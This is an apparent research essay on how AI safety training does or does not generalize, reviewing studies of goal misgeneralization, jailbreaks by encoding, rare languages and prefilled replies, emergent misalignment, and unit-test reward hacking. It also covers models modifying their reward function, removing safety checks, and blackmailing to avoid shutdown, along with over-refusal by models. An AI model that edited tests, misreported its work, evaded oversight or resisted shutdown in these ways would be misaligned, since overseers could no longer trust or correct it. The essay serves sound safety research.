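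This sounds reassuring, but the same process could also weaken good dispositions. One way it could happen is through the penalty on large parameter values. With step size η and a penalty of strength λ, each update multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ before adding the effect of the gradient. A parameter that no gradient supports therefore keeps a fraction

(1 − ηλ)^t

of its value after t updates. If ηλ is one in 100,000, about 37 percent remains after 100,000 updates and less than 1 percent after 500,000. Nothing in the formula depends on what the parameter was for.

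Suppose the agent learned from human writing that one should report a faulty test, and its developers then train it for a long time on tasks whose tests are all correct. Any circuitry that serves only to report faulty tests will shrink as fast as circuitry that serves only to exploit them. Other updates may also overwrite both. Screening faulty tasks out of training prevents updates that favor the exploit, but it might also slowly weaken the safe behavior that the developers hoped to see instead.

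A disposition is more likely to survive training if it shares circuitry with something the agent does often. An agent that regularly has to describe its results accurately may keep much of what it needs to report a faulty test. Stopping halfway through a job when an operator asks has no obvious counterpart in ordinary tasks, so it may lack this protection. Scheming may have much of it, because a schemer can pursue its long-term goal with the same planning ability it uses for programming. A schemer also has to check for opportunities throughout training, so only its response to finding one goes unpracticed.

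Redwood Research mentions another limit to the suggestion. Developers usually evaluate a model before deploying it, which selects for models that pass evaluations, separately from any reward in training. This selection could sustain an ability to seek deployment by other means, both in schemers and in models that want influence for its own sake.

Dispositions that depend on regularly used circuitry are thus more likely to survive atrophy, whether or not they are safe. To find out which dispositions these are, researchers could give a model a safe disposition and an exploit, train it for a long time without sampling either, and test at intervals how much of each remains.

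### Whether capability or alignment generalizes further

A model will use an exploit in a new situation only if its skills carry over and its good behavior does not. If the agent can't handle large Rust projects, it won't edit their tests competently either. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares claims that capabilities generalize better than alignment, and he expects some team to eventually build an AI that performs well far outside its training. Beren Millidge argues that alignment generalizes better than capabilities, mainly because it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about.

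*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives two arguments for Soares's side. The first is that almost any training improves general ability, even when the developers make a mistake, while good values require much more precise training. If developers mean to train a model on weather data but accidentally give it the Spanish Wikipedia, it will learn less about weather but still know more than it did before. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model learns the wrong lesson about honesty, though it may become more skillful.

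This argument mostly concerns mistakes in sampled situations. The second argument applies directly to unsampled situations, because it concerns what happens after training. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that answers involving logarithms start with the digit 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, the calculation conflicts with other results or its program doesn't work, and a capable model will look for the error and fix it. Now suppose the model has learned a desire to be nice, mixed with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but no failed calculation will show that the desire is a mistake. Whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on what else it values.

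The essay compares this with human evolution. A rush of adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers but doesn't help with a math test, so people who want to do well try to control it. Evolution also gave people a desire for sex, which leads to children less reliably now that condoms exist, but people don't see this as a fault to correct.

For a coding agent, the difference between capability and alignment is even larger, because feedback from the environment can favor the exploit. When the agent meets a faulty test in an unsampled situation, it can still see whether the test passes. This feedback helps the agent find its own mistakes, but it also shows an honest solution failing and an edited test passing, with no sign that the user would have preferred a report of the faulty test.

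Millidge's argument is strongest for knowledge of what people want. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about honesty and fairness, and recognizing that a user would object to an edited test is surely easier than writing a large program. So this knowledge may well carry over to new situations better than programming skill does. But the agents that edit tests in benchmarks such as ImpossibleBench can often understand that nobody wants them to. The ease of judging outcomes doesn't settle whether an agent will act on this knowledge.

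A model that already cares about honesty could correct some of its own lapses, much as it corrects a bad calculation. It can check its claim that all tests pass, and ask the user when instructions are unclear. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* grants that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended, but points out that the trainers would first have to instill this desire and make it strong enough to dominate the model's decisions.

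On balance, the second argument is a reason for pessimism. In unsampled situations, feedback from the world still corrects a model's beliefs and plans, but it corrects the model's aims only if the model already has aims that lead it to accept correction. To measure the gap between skill and safe behavior, researchers would have to test both in the same models, in situations progressively less like those in training. They would need to test the behavior itself, since a quiz on ethics would mostly measure knowledge.

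### Exploits found by planning

A model can also find an exploit by thinking ahead. Suppose that before it acts, our agent considers many plans, predicts the result of each and chooses the one it rates highest. If one plan in a million involves editing the tests, an agent that considers ten plans will almost never find one, but an agent that considers a million probably will. It can do so even if it has never edited tests before and no update has rewarded doing so.

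Whether the model makes the edit depends on how it rates plans. If it rates them only by whether the tests will pass, and no honest program can pass, it will choose the edit. If it rates any plan that involves tampering very low, a longer search will only find better ways to do the job or explain the problem. If it recognizes most but not all kinds of tampering, a longer search is more likely to find a kind it misses. This is Turner's objection to robust grading, applied to an evaluator inside the model.

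*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a companion to Redwood Research's essay, explains why two models that edited the same tests in training may behave differently later. A capable model that seeks reward has a reason to look for new ways of getting it whenever they become available, so it is likely to find exploits unlike any it has seen. A kludge that edits tests out of habit probably won't generalize to unprecedented strategies.

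Belrose and Pope doubt that even a powerful internal search would lead to coherent scheming. They imagine a system that plans operations in a hospital. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that as N grows, the system will find plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform surgery, rather than blackmail the administrators or hack its own server.

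They are probably right about systems that match plans against patterns from past cases. But a plan for a hospital that never operates is still an exploit in our sense, since it scores well and nobody wants it. The example also doesn't cover systems that rate plans by accurately predicting their consequences. Such a system might give a good score to a plan to blackmail the administrators, because the blackmail really would prevent lawsuits.

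Planning can extend safe behavior to unsampled situations, just as it extends exploits. An agent that wants its user to know about a faulty test, but finds that it can't send messages, might leave a note in the project's documentation, although training never rewarded such a note. So planning doesn't by itself favor exploits or safe behavior, but it makes an agent's aims matter more in unsampled situations and its practiced habits matter less.

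The case for pessimism is stronger because some unsafe actions are useful for very many aims. An agent that wants to finish its task, earn reward or fill the world with paperclips can usually do so better if it keeps running and has more access. Reporting honestly and accepting shutdown serve far fewer aims, so an agent that plans well is likely to do them reliably only if it values them for themselves or expects a penalty for doing otherwise. The time span of its aims also matters. Redwood Research notes that a model concerned only with a short episode can hardly take over the world before the episode ends, while one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has much more time.

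Researchers can separate the effect of search from the effect of aims by keeping a model's parameters fixed and varying how many plans it may consider in situations not sampled in training. If more search leads to more exploits only in models that have learned to value passing a test above what the user wants, the problem lies in what training taught them to value. If it leads to more exploits even in models that otherwise seem honest, either they are less honest than they seemed or their planning finds exploits that they fail to recognize as exploits. This test would not detect changes in a model's aims during use. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* cautions that reflection and deliberation might be the main source of an AI's motivations, and much of that could happen after training.

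## Experiments in which safe behavior stopped where training stopped

The arguments so far don't determine g, the rate of exploits in unsampled situations. Researchers have tested models in many kinds of situations that training left out, and the models often stopped behaving well. This fits the symmetry argument, but other causes can produce the same result. The model may lack the skill to behave well in the new situation, or training may have taught it a rule that was right in every sampled situation but is wrong in the new one.

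What a model would have done without the training can help explain its bad behavior in an unsampled situation. If it would have behaved just as badly, the training probably didn't affect its behavior there. If the bad behavior is new, it generalized from the situations that training did sample.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

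The reward was correct in training and would have been correct in the new levels. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, just as always-report and edit-both did in the eight-situation table. The agents still got past the obstacles, so they didn't lack skill. But a lack of updates can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained network doesn't run to the end of a level. Training taught the agents to do that, and the habit carried over to levels where it was wrong.

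In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 trials. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The same training run had produced two different errors, one in where the agent went and one in what it valued.

An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up fairly often, because the coin is sometimes in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline that chose randomly between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50 percent. An agent can therefore succeed in nearly 60 percent of levels even if it has almost completely failed to learn the intended goal.

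Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. When the share was just 2 percent, the agents went for a moved coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. If an agent that only goes right misses 44.5 percent of moved coins, as the baseline did, then it misses about 0.9 percent of all coins in this training set (2 percent of 44.5 percent). So a difference in reward of less than 1 percent was enough to redirect most of the agents' behavior toward the coin.

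Adding a little variety to training was not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese it had to find was always in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Training did include mazes where going to the corner failed, but there were too few of them or the penalty was too small.

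How training uses the rare levels also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on the levels that expose the mistake, so these methods select those levels more often. They produced the intended behavior even when such levels were too rare for ordinary random sampling to do so, and in one maze a 1 percent share was enough.

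### Shields without monsters

Rohin Shah, whose objection to Turner came up earlier, later studied such failures with colleagues at DeepMind. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent moves around a grid. It gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent should therefore collect shields while monsters remain, then switch to apples once the monsters are gone.

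Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix the problem, because they included periods without monsters.

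Here too, the agent learned the wrong lesson from sampled situations, and no later update corrected it. The training data contained information that could have distinguished the two goals, since apples had earned reward and shields never had. The agent also created the unsampled situation itself by succeeding. Coding agents could have the same problem if developers train them on short tasks and then use them for long ones, where their own earlier work creates situations that short tasks never reach.

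Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. They also discuss a case they did not design, in which InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If training included few harmful questions, the model might have learned to give informative answers and then done so even where it shouldn't. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have rewarded the same answer. Without the training records, one can't tell whether the model gave this advice because training included too few harmful questions or because raters rewarded harmful answers.

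### Requests in unfamiliar forms

The same difficulty affects most research on language models, whose developers rarely publish their safety data. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the term "mismatched generalization" for a common pattern in which a model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gave it its abilities. When a harmful request is in a form that the model understands but its safety training didn't cover, the model can answer it, although it would refuse the same request in plain English.

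Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests based on ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3 percent of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. When the researchers put the requests into a computer encoding that people seldom type, GPT-4 answered 34 percent and Claude 38 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 percent of the encoded requests, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding but refused less reliably than when asked directly.

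GPT-4 still refused 66 percent of the encoded requests and Claude 56 percent, although their safety training probably included nothing like them. In milder variants of the same test, GPT-4 answered at most 16 percent of requests and Claude at most 3 percent. These refusals would be hard to explain if models behaved safely only in the kinds of situations they were trained on.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect, since they had no access to the models' training data. They also describe another cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt puts safety in conflict with the model's training to follow instructions. An unusual format usually comes with instructions about how to reply, so part of the gap may come from the model following instructions, which training did sample and reward.

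There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request framed as role play, and for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other kind of attack worked. The extra training seems to have caused some over-refusal and protected Claude against the form of attack it covered, but not against other forms.

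### Little-used languages

These models are now several generations old. Nobody needs to use a strange encoding, but people make requests in Swahili or Khmer every day, so languages are a more natural test. Early studies found that when language models refused a harmful request in English, they often answered it in a little-used language.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how often three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused harmful requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9 percent of the requests in the ten most common languages, 78.9 percent in seven less common ones, and 43.9 percent in the six rarest, which include Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The drop was much larger for Qwen, from 85.6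 to 28.8 percent, than for Gemma, from 94.5 to 70.3 percent.

The models seem to have understood the rare languages well enough to detect the harm. Aziz and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in the ten common languages, and the same direction also worked in the rare ones. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along it than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, even where the model usually failed to refuse.

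But harmful requests scored lower in the rare languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. When Aziz and colleagues increased the activations along this direction, many but not all of the refusals came back. The models had learned something about harm that carried over to Khmer, but too weakly to produce a refusal every time. This resembles the unsampled Rust project in the earlier three-feature example, where the score for safe behavior stopped at 0.5 instead of reaching 1.

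The largest current models no longer show much of a gap between languages on the older tests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 on MultiJail, a benchmark on which earlier models gave more unsafe answers in rarer languages. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rarest and most common languages differed by at most 1 percentage point. Optimistically, refusals may carry over to languages with little safety data if a model knows those languages well enough. But the gap may also have closed because the developers added safety data in those languages, and this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

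A closed gap can also be misleading if a model refuses too much everywhere. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares harmful requests with harmless ones that differ only slightly. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B almost never answered the harmful requests, but it refused many of the harmless ones in every language tested. It had learned to refuse anything that looked dangerous, which transfers across languages more easily than distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

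### The first few words of a reply

Safety training can also fail to cover the later part of a single reply. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the request and everything it has written so far. A half-written harmful answer is therefore a different situation from the request alone, and training may never have sampled it.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B from before and after safety training. They measured how much the training had changed each model's predictions at each token of harmful answers. The changes were large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

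Once a model has started a refusal, it can easily finish it, even without safety training. A Llama model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the words. The safety-trained version began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of the requests. Ordinary text rarely contains an apology followed by full compliance, so a model could earn nearly all of the reward in safety training by changing only how its replies begin.

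A short calculation shows why training then leaves the rest alone. Let a be the probability that the model begins a harmful answer and c the probability that it continues once it has begun. If a complete harmful answer costs D points of reward, the average cost is D · a · c. By the same calculation as for two actions earlier, the gradient on the model's preference for continuing has size

D · a · c(1 − c)

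As the model gets better at refusing from the start, it learns less about stopping once it has begun a harmful reply. Suppose D is 1 and c is 0.9. When the model begins half its replies harmfully, the gradient is 0.045. Once training has reduced this to one reply in a thousand, the gradient is 0.00009, which is 500 times smaller, although c is still 0.9.

Qi and colleagues give the same explanation, in words, for reinforcement learning. Training on human-written examples has a similar gap, because people don't naturally write replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse.

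To test behavior past this point, Qi and colleagues had the safety-trained Llama model continue harmful answers that had already been started. It produced harmful text in 42.1 percent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and in 57.0 percent when given the first forty, compared with almost none when it wrote the whole reply itself. Of these studies, this is the clearest case of a failure where training applied no pressure. Deep in the reply, the model still behaved much like the version without safety training, so the failure can be explained without assuming that the model learned anything new.

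Models don't seem to lose the ability to recognize harm either. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes strong signs of harmfulness in models' internal activations far into a reply. These signs become stronger as the harmful text gets longer, but they are clear mainly at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. Yet the model doesn't use this information to stop.

Qi and colleagues addressed this by adding the missing situations to training. They built 256 examples in which a reply starts with 1 to 100 harmful tokens and then turns into a refusal. During further training, they used these examples with the harmful opening half of the time and without it otherwise, and mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behavior. The failure rates fell from between 42 and 57 percent to between 2.8 and 4.5 percent, and the model remained almost as useful.

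The openings in this test were 5 to 40 tokens long, well within the range that the new examples covered. The new training also made other kinds of attack less successful, though unevenly. The success rate of one, which searches automatically for text that defeats refusals, fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent on one set of requests and from 65.6 to 19.0 percent on another. The rate for a third kind of attack, which varies how the model picks its words, fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent and from 84.3 to 1.0 percent. The model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

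Later work has used other methods to extend the effect of safety training deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides the training into stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under a standard method.

### From refusing to acting

A model that can use tools may do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by sending money or changing a record with a short structured command, known as a tool call. Safety training has mostly rewarded and penalized text, which raises the question of whether refusals carry over to actions.

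Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching versions of the same requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In one version the model could only chat, while in another it had tools, such as one for retrieving patient records. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or skipping a required approval. Their main measure counts only the requests that a model refused in chat:

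divergence = (requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Each model received 384 harmful requests. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of them in chat and then made an unsafe tool call for about 150 of those. The last two columns of the table show how the divergence changed when the model's general instructions were neutral or contained safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | With neutral instructions | With safety reminders |
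|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model mostly avoided harm by not using its tools. It made tool calls for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

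The models had refused these requests in chat, so they could evidently detect the harm, but they may have detected it less strongly when tools were present. Gupta and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations associated with refusal. Activity along this direction was lower with tools in four of the five models, and in all five, lower activity predicted unsafe calls. When they restored the activity to its level in chat, between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model. The models then mostly made no tool call, rather than a safer one.

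So weak carry-over of refusal explains part of the gap, and in some models only a small part. Another possible cause is that developers train models to use tools by rewarding completed calls. A model could wrongly learn from these sampled situations to make any call a user requests. Gupta and colleagues' data can't distinguish this from a lack of safety training with tools.

Their requests also changed with the setting, because the versions with tools named the tools to use, so some of the difference might come from the wording. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used identical prompts in both settings and reports no violations in chat, but violation rates of up to 85 percent when the model had tools. Anthropic's study of reward hacking also found a model that behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks.

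None of this is much evidence about long tasks. Gupta and colleagues gave their models no memory or planning system, so a model that behaved well in their test might still go wrong hours into a project, as the agent with the shields did after its 25th step.

When safety training does include actions, its effects may last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that carry out legitimate but risky requests. One language model simulates the agents' tools, and another scores the agents for safety and helpfulness. The researchers trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness alone. They expected the second round of training to undo much of the first, but 84 percent of the safety gains remained. This counts against the fear that good dispositions fade quickly once training stops rewarding them. It doesn't show that the agents would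 be safe in other kinds of tasks, and the simulation included no one trying to mislead them.

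## Experiments in which trained habits spread to new situations

Other experiments start with a model that behaves acceptably in one situation, train it only in others, and find that its behavior in the first has changed. Since no training took place in the first situation, the change must come from training in the others. But any fine-tuning can disturb a model's behavior, so the better experiments also train a second copy, for comparison, on closely matched data that lacks the bad habit.

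### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, the spread of a narrow bad habit to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

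Betley and colleagues also trained copies on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither copy became broadly misaligned on the usual questions. So fine-tuning on code, even insecure code, was not enough to cause the spread.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They tested the trained models on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi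 scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on wrong answers in any of the eight fields became misaligned, slightly more so if the errors were subtle, while those trained on correct answers did not.

A full wrong answer contains a lot of information, and the models might have picked up traces of the malicious instructions used to generate it. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which gives the model no written answers to copy. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This training also produced misalignment in many of the fields tested, and some models took on another character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". The misalignment was stronger in a version that had received no safety training.

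Others have replicated the result on different models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

The premise that training exerts no pressure on unsampled situations is true here only of selection pressure. No grader scored an answer about robbing banks, but training on bad car maintenance advice made that answer more likely. Screening exploits out of one kind of task is not enough to keep them from appearing in it if training rewards bad behavior elsewhere.

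As the symmetry argument requires, a model could have fitted the bad examples just as well by giving bad advice only about cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that the broad solution is easier to reach because pre-training has already taught the model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Making such a character more active makes bad car advice more likely, along with everything else the character does. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives, but found no strong case of a run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

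Emergent misalignment is also less general than the most alarming examples suggest. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as vulnerable code from public projects and wrong solutions to math problems, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned, excluding those from versions of the model that had become incoherent. The severely misaligned models had been trained on synthetic data in which every answer was deliberately wrong.

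But data can have this effect without looking harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, whereas training on a control dataset of popular tastes had no such effect. A developer who checked the training data only for harmful content would have had no reason to remove these examples.

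### From hacked tests to deception

Insecure code and bad advice count as exploits in our sense only if a flawed reward favors them. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), the Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, studied exploits directly. After being rewarded for increasingly serious forms of specification gaming, the model modified its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, by Turner's count. He takes this as evidence that models don't care about tampering with reward. Wang and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that training on overt gaming generalizes to some extent to subtler and more elaborate forms.

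The two readings are compatible, because a habit can spread and still be rare in its new setting. But even rare behavior can matter if training continues there. At Turner's rate, another 100,000 attempts would include about 24 successful changes to the reward function, and each would add an update in favor of tampering. The spread of a habit can thus lead training to sample and reward an action that it would otherwise almost never sample.

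Later studies looked for wider effects. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), is a dataset of narrow examples of reward hacking, paired with a closely matched control dataset. Tan and colleagues reproduced the paper's main result with GPT-4.1, which became broadly misaligned after training on the hacks but not after training on the controls.

Wang and colleagues studied the case closest to our coding agent, a model in the o3-mini family that learned to hack unit tests through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The grader did not detect when the model modified the tests, and by the end of training the model was hacking about 80 percent of the time. A comparison model trained on the same distribution of tasks with a stricter grader almost never tried to hack. They also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of modified, skipped or hard-coded tests, and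 another on honest solutions.

None of these models gave a misaligned answer on the 44 prompts, so OpenAI's hacking models did not become openly malicious. But the hacking o3-mini was more likely than its comparison model to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. The hacking GPT-4o also did worse than its comparison model on both tests, and on a third test, about events after its training data ended.

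Stricter grading on programming tasks also improved behavior in these unsampled situations, although the evidence is only one pair of runs. During training, deception about tools and sabotage of oversight became more common in the hacking o3-mini and less common in the comparison model. The two runs differed in how they graded tests, and neither trained the model to be honest about missing tools.

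### What benign data repairs

Good habits might also spread easily enough to undo bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of training on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with programming, lowered the score to 0.5 percent.

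The 6,000 examples were the full dataset, not the smallest number that would have caused the damage, so comparing them with the 120 good examples doesn't show that good examples are fifty times as powerful. GPT-4o had also behaved well before, after far more alignment training than either of these short runs, so the good examples may have restored a disposition that was still mostly intact. The repair was also incomplete. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level by the end of training, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

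Dubiński and colleagues examined what remains after such repairs. They first trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in varying proportions. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. With only 20 percent insecure code, 22.3 percent of the answers were misaligned. The formatting instruction triggered misbehavior across topics unrelated to code, an effect they call conditional misalignment.

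The cue can also be a topic. Another of their datasets contained recipes in which every fish dish had a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20 percent fish dishes, GPT-4o answered safely when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A linear score like the one used earlier for three situations can reproduce most of this pattern. Each question has one feature that is always 1 and a second that is 1 only if the prompt looks like programming. As before, a positive score means the model leans toward safe behavior, and a negative score means it leans toward misbehavior. The insecure-code examples have features (1, 1) and a target of −1, so training that starts from zero sets both weights to −0.5.

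If we mix in benign chat, with features (1, 0) and a target of 1, the only weights that fit both kinds of example are 1 and −2. The chat corrects the score of ordinary questions, but the weight on the programming cue must then account for the bad examples by itself. If we instead train on the benign chat afterwards, without the insecure code, the first weight rises to 1 and the second stays at −0.5.

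| Training data | Toy score, ordinary question | Toy score, programming cue | GPT-4o misaligned, ordinary question | GPT-4o misaligned, programming cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | −0.5 | −1 | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with benign chat | 1 | −1 | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | 1 | 0.5 | close to 0 | 0.41% |

Dubiński and colleagues report the measured rates, including those from the original study. The toy model exaggerates the problem with mixing, since the real rate under the cue fell by about two-thirds. But it correctly predicts that benign chat works better after the bad examples than alongside them. In the last row, the remaining misalignment was small and came from two of the eight questions, though the original GPT-4o had none.

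Adding chat data to training makes ordinary chat a sampled situation, so updates can correct a bad habit there directly. Responses to prompts that resemble the bad examples benefit only indirectly, and if the bad examples are mixed in with the chat data, they keep reinforcing the habit on those prompts. A coding agent that has earned reward by editing tests might therefore seem repaired to a developer who only chats with it. The remaining habit is difficult to test for because a developer who doesn't know which examples were bad is unlikely to guess which prompts trigger it.

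### Alignment training on tests it did not include

Developers would like good behavior to spread to situations where the model did not already behave well, but this is harder to show. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to this behavior in Claude 4, the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training.

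Anthropic considered two explanations for the behavior. Faulty rewards in later training might have encouraged it, or the model might have acquired it in pre-training and kept it because later training did too little to discourage it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training had consisted of ordinary chat. This is an example of the symmetry argument's bottom-left case in a commercial model. Safe behavior lacked support because training hadn't sampled the situations where it was needed, so how often the model used exploits in those situations depended on what it had learned from pre-training text.

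Anthropic then tried several fixes. Training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate automated assessment held out from training. Anthropic reports that alignment did improve when it trained Claude on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, although these looked nothing like any of the tests. Training Claude to explain why some actions were preferable to others also worked better than training it only on demonstrations of the right action.

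Training on the prompts closest to the test carried over least to other tests, the opposite of what one would expect if influence weakened with distance from the training data. A plausible explanation is that the model could fit those prompts with a narrow rule against blackmail, whereas the documents described a character whose traits apply to many situations, rather like the malicious characters in emergent misalignment.

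Earlier training can also change how a model generalizes from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the models' intended values, between pre-training and alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. The alignment training samples alone therefore did not determine how broadly the training generalized, or toward which values.

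The benefits of such documents have limits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* starts from the worry that models trained on a lot of text about misaligned AI may become misaligned themselves. Training on documents about alignment continued to help in chat and in some agentic tests close to the documents' subject, but it did not broadly improve results on tests of scheming.

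Reinforcement learning can spread good behavior too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the fields used for training, and that these improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This is the closest beneficial counterpart to emergent misalignment, although the scenarios were deliberately chosen to be broad, unlike the insecure code used to produce emergent misalignment.

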